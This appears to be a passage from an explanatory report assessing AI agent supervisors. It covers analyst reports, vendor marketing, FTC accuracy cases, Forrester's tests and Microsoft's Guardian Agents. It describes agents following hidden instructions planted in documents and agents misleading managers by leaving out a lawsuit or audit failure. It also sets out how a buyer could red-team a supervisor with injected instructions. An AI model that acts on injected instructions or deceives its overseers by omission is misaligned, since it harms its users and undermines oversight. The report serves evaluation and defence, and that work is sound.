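Companies also buy such products to comply with the law. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), a forecast for a neighbouring market, projects that effective governance technology could reduce regulatory expenses by 20%. A company could save that money by producing its audit documents more cheaply, even if the technology prevented no harmful actions.

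### How a listing turned into leadership

According to Orchid's article, a Gartner Market Guide "does not rate or position vendors". It describes an early market and names some representative vendors as examples. The day after the guide came out, NeuralTrust (2026) correctly announced that Gartner had named it a Representative Vendor. But later in the same press release, its chief executive, Joan Vendrell, referred to "being recognized as leaders by Gartner". TechIntelPro's *NeuralTrust Named in Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents* then repeated the quotation.

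"Leader" is a formal category in a different Gartner publication, the Magic Quadrant, which sorts a market's vendors into four groups, though Vendrell may have meant the word loosely. Anyone who read only the quotation could reasonably believe Gartner had compared NeuralTrust with its competitors and put it near the top. The release lists what the product does, such as detecting unusual activity, but gives no error rates.

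Wayfound (2026) was more careful. Its release names the category in which Gartner listed the company and introduces the chief executive's interpretation with "We believe". It also includes Gartner's disclaimer that the firm endorses no vendor and that readers should not treat its research as statements of fact.

This account of the guide is more accurate, but it gives no more information about how well the product detects harm. Wayfound's main outside credential is SOC 2 Type II, for which an auditor examines whether a company's controls, such as those protecting customers' data, worked over a period of time. These controls matter when a supervisor reads confidential records, but a company could pass the audit even if its product never recognised a harmful action.

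Polygraf AI quotes Gartner's description of guardian agents and the forecast about unauthorised transactions, then adds, "that's exactly what we built". The forecast is about what causes a problem, so it can't support a claim that one product solves it.

Analyst firms earn money from research subscriptions, conferences and advice, and their customers include buyers and sellers of technology. Vendors can also pay to distribute reports that mention them. AgilePoint, a listed vendor, offers the full Market Guide free on its website, "courtesy of AgilePoint". Analyst firms therefore have a commercial reason to publish reports that vendors want to distribute, and a report that predicts rapid growth is easier to use in marketing than one that doubts the products work. Gartner also benefits if a category it named becomes important. But Gartner needs buyers to trust its research, and these incentives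 don't show that any vendor paid for its place in the guide.

### Rankings as opinion

A formal ranking isn't necessarily better evidence of performance. ZL Technologies, which sold email archiving software, sued Gartner in 2009 for placing it among the "Niche Players" in a Magic Quadrant. ZL argued that buyers would take the placement as a warning against its products, according to Research Live (2010). A district court dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal in *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner Group, Inc* (2011).

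The legal question was whether a reasonable person could read the ranking as a statement of objective fact. The judges considered the general tenor of the reports, whether the language was figurative, and whether anyone could prove the statement true or false. They decided the ranking was opinion, partly because its two axes, "ability to execute" and "completeness of vision", were abstract qualities that Gartner had chosen. Only one of the 15 categories behind the axes directly concerned the vendor's product or service. The judges found no indication that Gartner had tested products, and noted that it based its views on conversations with customers and references supplied by vendors.

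The court decided that Gartner wasn't liable for its opinion, but didn't decide whether the opinion was right. The decision is not a binding precedent, and Gartner may have changed its methods since. Research Live's *ZL calls Gartner stance on libel suit ‘misleading’* reports ZL's objection that companies expect more from Gartner than opinions without a basis in fact. But an opinion can rest on useful facts, such as what customers tell an analyst about whether a product is easy to install and whether the vendor answers the telephone.

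Customers are less reliable judges of a supervisor's accuracy, because they notice false alarms more readily than missed harms. If 10 of 10,000 actions were harmful, a supervisor with auto mode's published error rates would cause about 40 needless interruptions and miss about two harmful actions. A supervisor that approved everything would cause no interruptions and miss all ten. If customers discovered only a tenth of the missed harms, they would know of at most one in either case, and might well prefer the supervisor that approved everything.

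The law doesn't treat every judgement about software as opinion. Winston & Strawn's *Potential Lanham Act Reverberations* (2023) describes a later case in which a security company had labelled a competitor's programs "malicious" and a "threat". The same appeals court held that these labels were statements of fact in that setting, so the competitor could sue over them. A buyer can similarly separate claims that can be checked, such as "blocks 95% of unauthorised refunds", from those that can't, such as "a visionary supervisor".

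### Forrester's tests

Forrester offers buyers something they can try for themselves. The first of its five tests is the $5,000 payment split to get under a cap. The table describes the other four, with the information each would require and a similar case that the supervisor should allow:

| Test | What goes wrong | What the supervisor needs | A similar case it should allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation awareness | An agent retrieves 200 customer records one at a time and compiles them into a database | A running count, and information about where the records go | A support agent answers 200 separate customers |
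| Cross-agent awareness | Five agents each contact the same customer on a day when policy allows one contact | A contact log shared by all the agents | The five agents contact five different customers |
| Oversight integrity | A manager approves a supplier because the agent left out a lawsuit and a failed quality audit | The company's own records on the supplier | The agent leaves out something irrelevant |
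| Goal preservation | A user asks for the cheapest suitable web host, and the agent recommends one that costs 40% more but is faster to set up | The original request and the prices | The user has since decided that speed matters more |

The last column isn't part of Forrester's tests, but without it a supervisor that blocked everything would pass. The shared contact log needs only conventional software. Recognising a misleading summary is much harder, because the agent needs no special permission to leave something out. A company could make this easier by requiring every supplier recommendation to include the legal and audit records, taken directly from the company's database.

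Forrester concludes that no single vendor "currently provides end-to-end agent governance". It groups vendors by approach and explains the weakness of each. Controls on credentials, for example, can stop an agent from reaching a system but can't control how it uses the access it has. Some platforms write the plan and have the agent only carry it out, which removes the planning ability that made the agent worth buying. Other products compare an agent's behaviour with its usual pattern and can stop it partway through a task.

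Forrester's assessment is an analyst's view of the market, not published test results for named products, and a vendor could make it out of date by improving its product. Forrester also sells research and advice, so it benefits when buyers believe that no single product is enough and that choosing a combination is difficult. Its tests are useful even to a buyer who distrusts it for that reason, because anyone can run them. But one correct answer per test proves little, so a buyer should write many versions of each.

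### Checks from outside the industry

The US Federal Trade Commission brought a deceptive advertising case against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. According to the complaint, independent testing found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose content. The model behind it had been trained or fine-tuned to classify academic writing. Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* adds that, according to the complaint, Workado hadn't tested whether the tool was as accurate on the marketing and other everyday text its users submitted.

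A supervisor tested on tidy repositories and sold to companies with untidy ones could fail in the same way. Accuracy would be an even less useful measure for a supervisor. If 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmful, a supervisor that approves all 10,000 is 99.9% accurate.

The FTC's final order allows Workado to make claims about how well its detection products work only if it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time, and requires it to keep that evidence. Buyers of supervisors could apply the same standard by asking for the test report that existed when the vendor published its figure. However, Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards for such evidence are still developing.

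The second case involved Evolv, which sells AI-powered weapons scanners, including to more than 800 schools. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. The school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, which led to a 50% false alarm rate. If that means the scanner flagged half of all harmless students, a school with 1,000 students would stop about 500 every morning. If it means half of all alarms were false, the school might stop only a few harmless students. Vendors of AI supervisors can report an equally ambiguous "false alarm rate".

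Evolv agreed to a settlement with the FTC that bars it from misrepresenting its accuracy or test results and lets some schools cancel their contracts. But the settlement came in November 2024, two years after the stabbing. The FTC doesn't certify products before sale, so a lack of FTC action on a supervisor doesn't mean the agency has approved it.

Independent laboratories can test products earlier. In computer security, AV-Comparatives runs competing antivirus products against the same malware and counts false alarms on harmless files. MITRE, an American non-profit, imitates the methods of known hacking groups and publishes what each product detected, without declaring a winner. Vendors usually pay to take part, so the laboratory has to control the test cases and publish poor results as readily as good ones.

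Testing AI supervisors this way is harder because malware is harmful on anyone's computer, whereas deleting a branch may be what the user asked for. Each test case therefore has to include what the agent was authorised to do, as Jing and colleagues' cases did.

Independent critics may need legal protection too. IPVM, a website that reviews security technology, criticised a company's claims about a fever-detection device, and the company sued. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reports that the Ninth Circuit ruled in IPVM's favour, but only after a long legal battle.

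Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026) reports that a Microsoft initiative will involve the US standards institute NIST and 40 organisations in developing open standards for safe AI systems that outsiders can verify. A common standard could make products easier to compare, but a vendor's support for it is not evidence that its own product would meet it.

### Seven questions for Microsoft

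On 19 October 2026, Microsoft announced new controls in a blog post, "Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed." They include Guardian Agents, which are part of Project Perception, a security system Microsoft launched in July. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools* quotes the post's argument that controls on a model "must sit outside the model", where the model can't bypass or tamper with them.

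Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026) describes an expense-claims agent that reads a hidden instruction in an outside document and attempts something unrelated to expenses. Microsoft's software assesses the risk using information from the company's accounts, devices, networks and data. It can then restrict the agent, for example by letting it read data but not write any, requiring a person's approval, isolating it or stopping it. A Guardian Agent investigates why the risk changed and recommends or applies a response within policies that people have set.

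| Question for a vendor | What Microsoft describes | What a buyer should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| What harm does the product prevent, and in what setting? | An expenses agent acting on a hidden instruction | A claim specific enough to test, such as the most attacks in 1,000 that would succeed |
| Which agents and actions does it cover? | It can discover 60 types of local agent, including Claude Code and Codex | The share of actions it can block, for each type |
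| How much of the protection comes from fixed limits? | Fixed controls surround the AI | Results with the Guardian Agents switched on and off |
| How often is it wrong? | An example of an attack it should detect | Both error rates, with the number and source of the test cases |
| How quickly does it act? | Continuous supervision at "machine speed" | The time from the first sign of trouble to the block, including any human approval |
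| Who has checked it? | Controls that are separate from the supervised model | Tests by someone who doesn't sell the product, and the name of the model it runs on |
| What can a customer use now? | Several Perception agents left preview in November | Whether the Guardian Agents did |

The question about coverage matters because a company can discover an agent without controlling it. The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* describes Guardian Agents as able to watch "every action of every agent", but that can be true only of agents the company has found and connected. Microsoft itself says in *Rethinking security for the age of AI* (2026) that a system like Perception is only as effective as what it can see and the actions it can take.

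Fixed limits may be the strongest part of the product. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) reports that company-wide policies prevent an agent from obtaining authority that its user lacks. Engineers can check such a rule, and it works regardless of how well the Guardian Agents judge risk. If a customer had no incidents for a year, these limits might be the main reason.

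Microsoft (2026) describes an attack campaign that grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000 in 85 minutes. A response that waits two hours for someone's approval would be too late to stop an attack like that. But Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* reports that security teams must approve Perception's high-impact actions. This is a sensible precaution against false alarms, but it means the response must sometimes wait for the person on duty.

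Microsoft is only partly independent. It can supervise agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, which goes some way towards meeting Gartner's argument for a layer that works across platforms, but it also invests in both companies and sells its own models and agents. Under30CEO's *AI Agent Security* reports that a TechCrunch writer called Microsoft's approach self-serving for such reasons. The criticism is fair, but only tests could show whether the controls are weak.

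*Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) lists four "blue team" agents and a Recon Agent as generally available from November. The blue team agents sort alerts, investigate attacks, write detection rules and provide threat information. Supervising a company's other AI agents is a different job, so a buyer should ask specifically about the Guardian Agents. Infobae reports that Microsoft's management platform, Agent 365, has more than 50 million agents, but that figure measures adoption, as Gartner's market forecasts do.

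A buyer can estimate the error rates itself instead of waiting for Microsoft to provide them. It could set up a copy of its expenses system with no real money and write 60 documents for the agent to read. Half would contain a hidden instruction to do something unauthorised, and half an unusual but legitimate request, such as a refund in a foreign currency. Running all 60 with and without the Guardian Agents would show what they add to the fixed limits. Even if all 30 attacks led the agent to attempt something harmful and the supervised system stopped every attempt, its miss rate for similar attacks could still be as high as about 10%.
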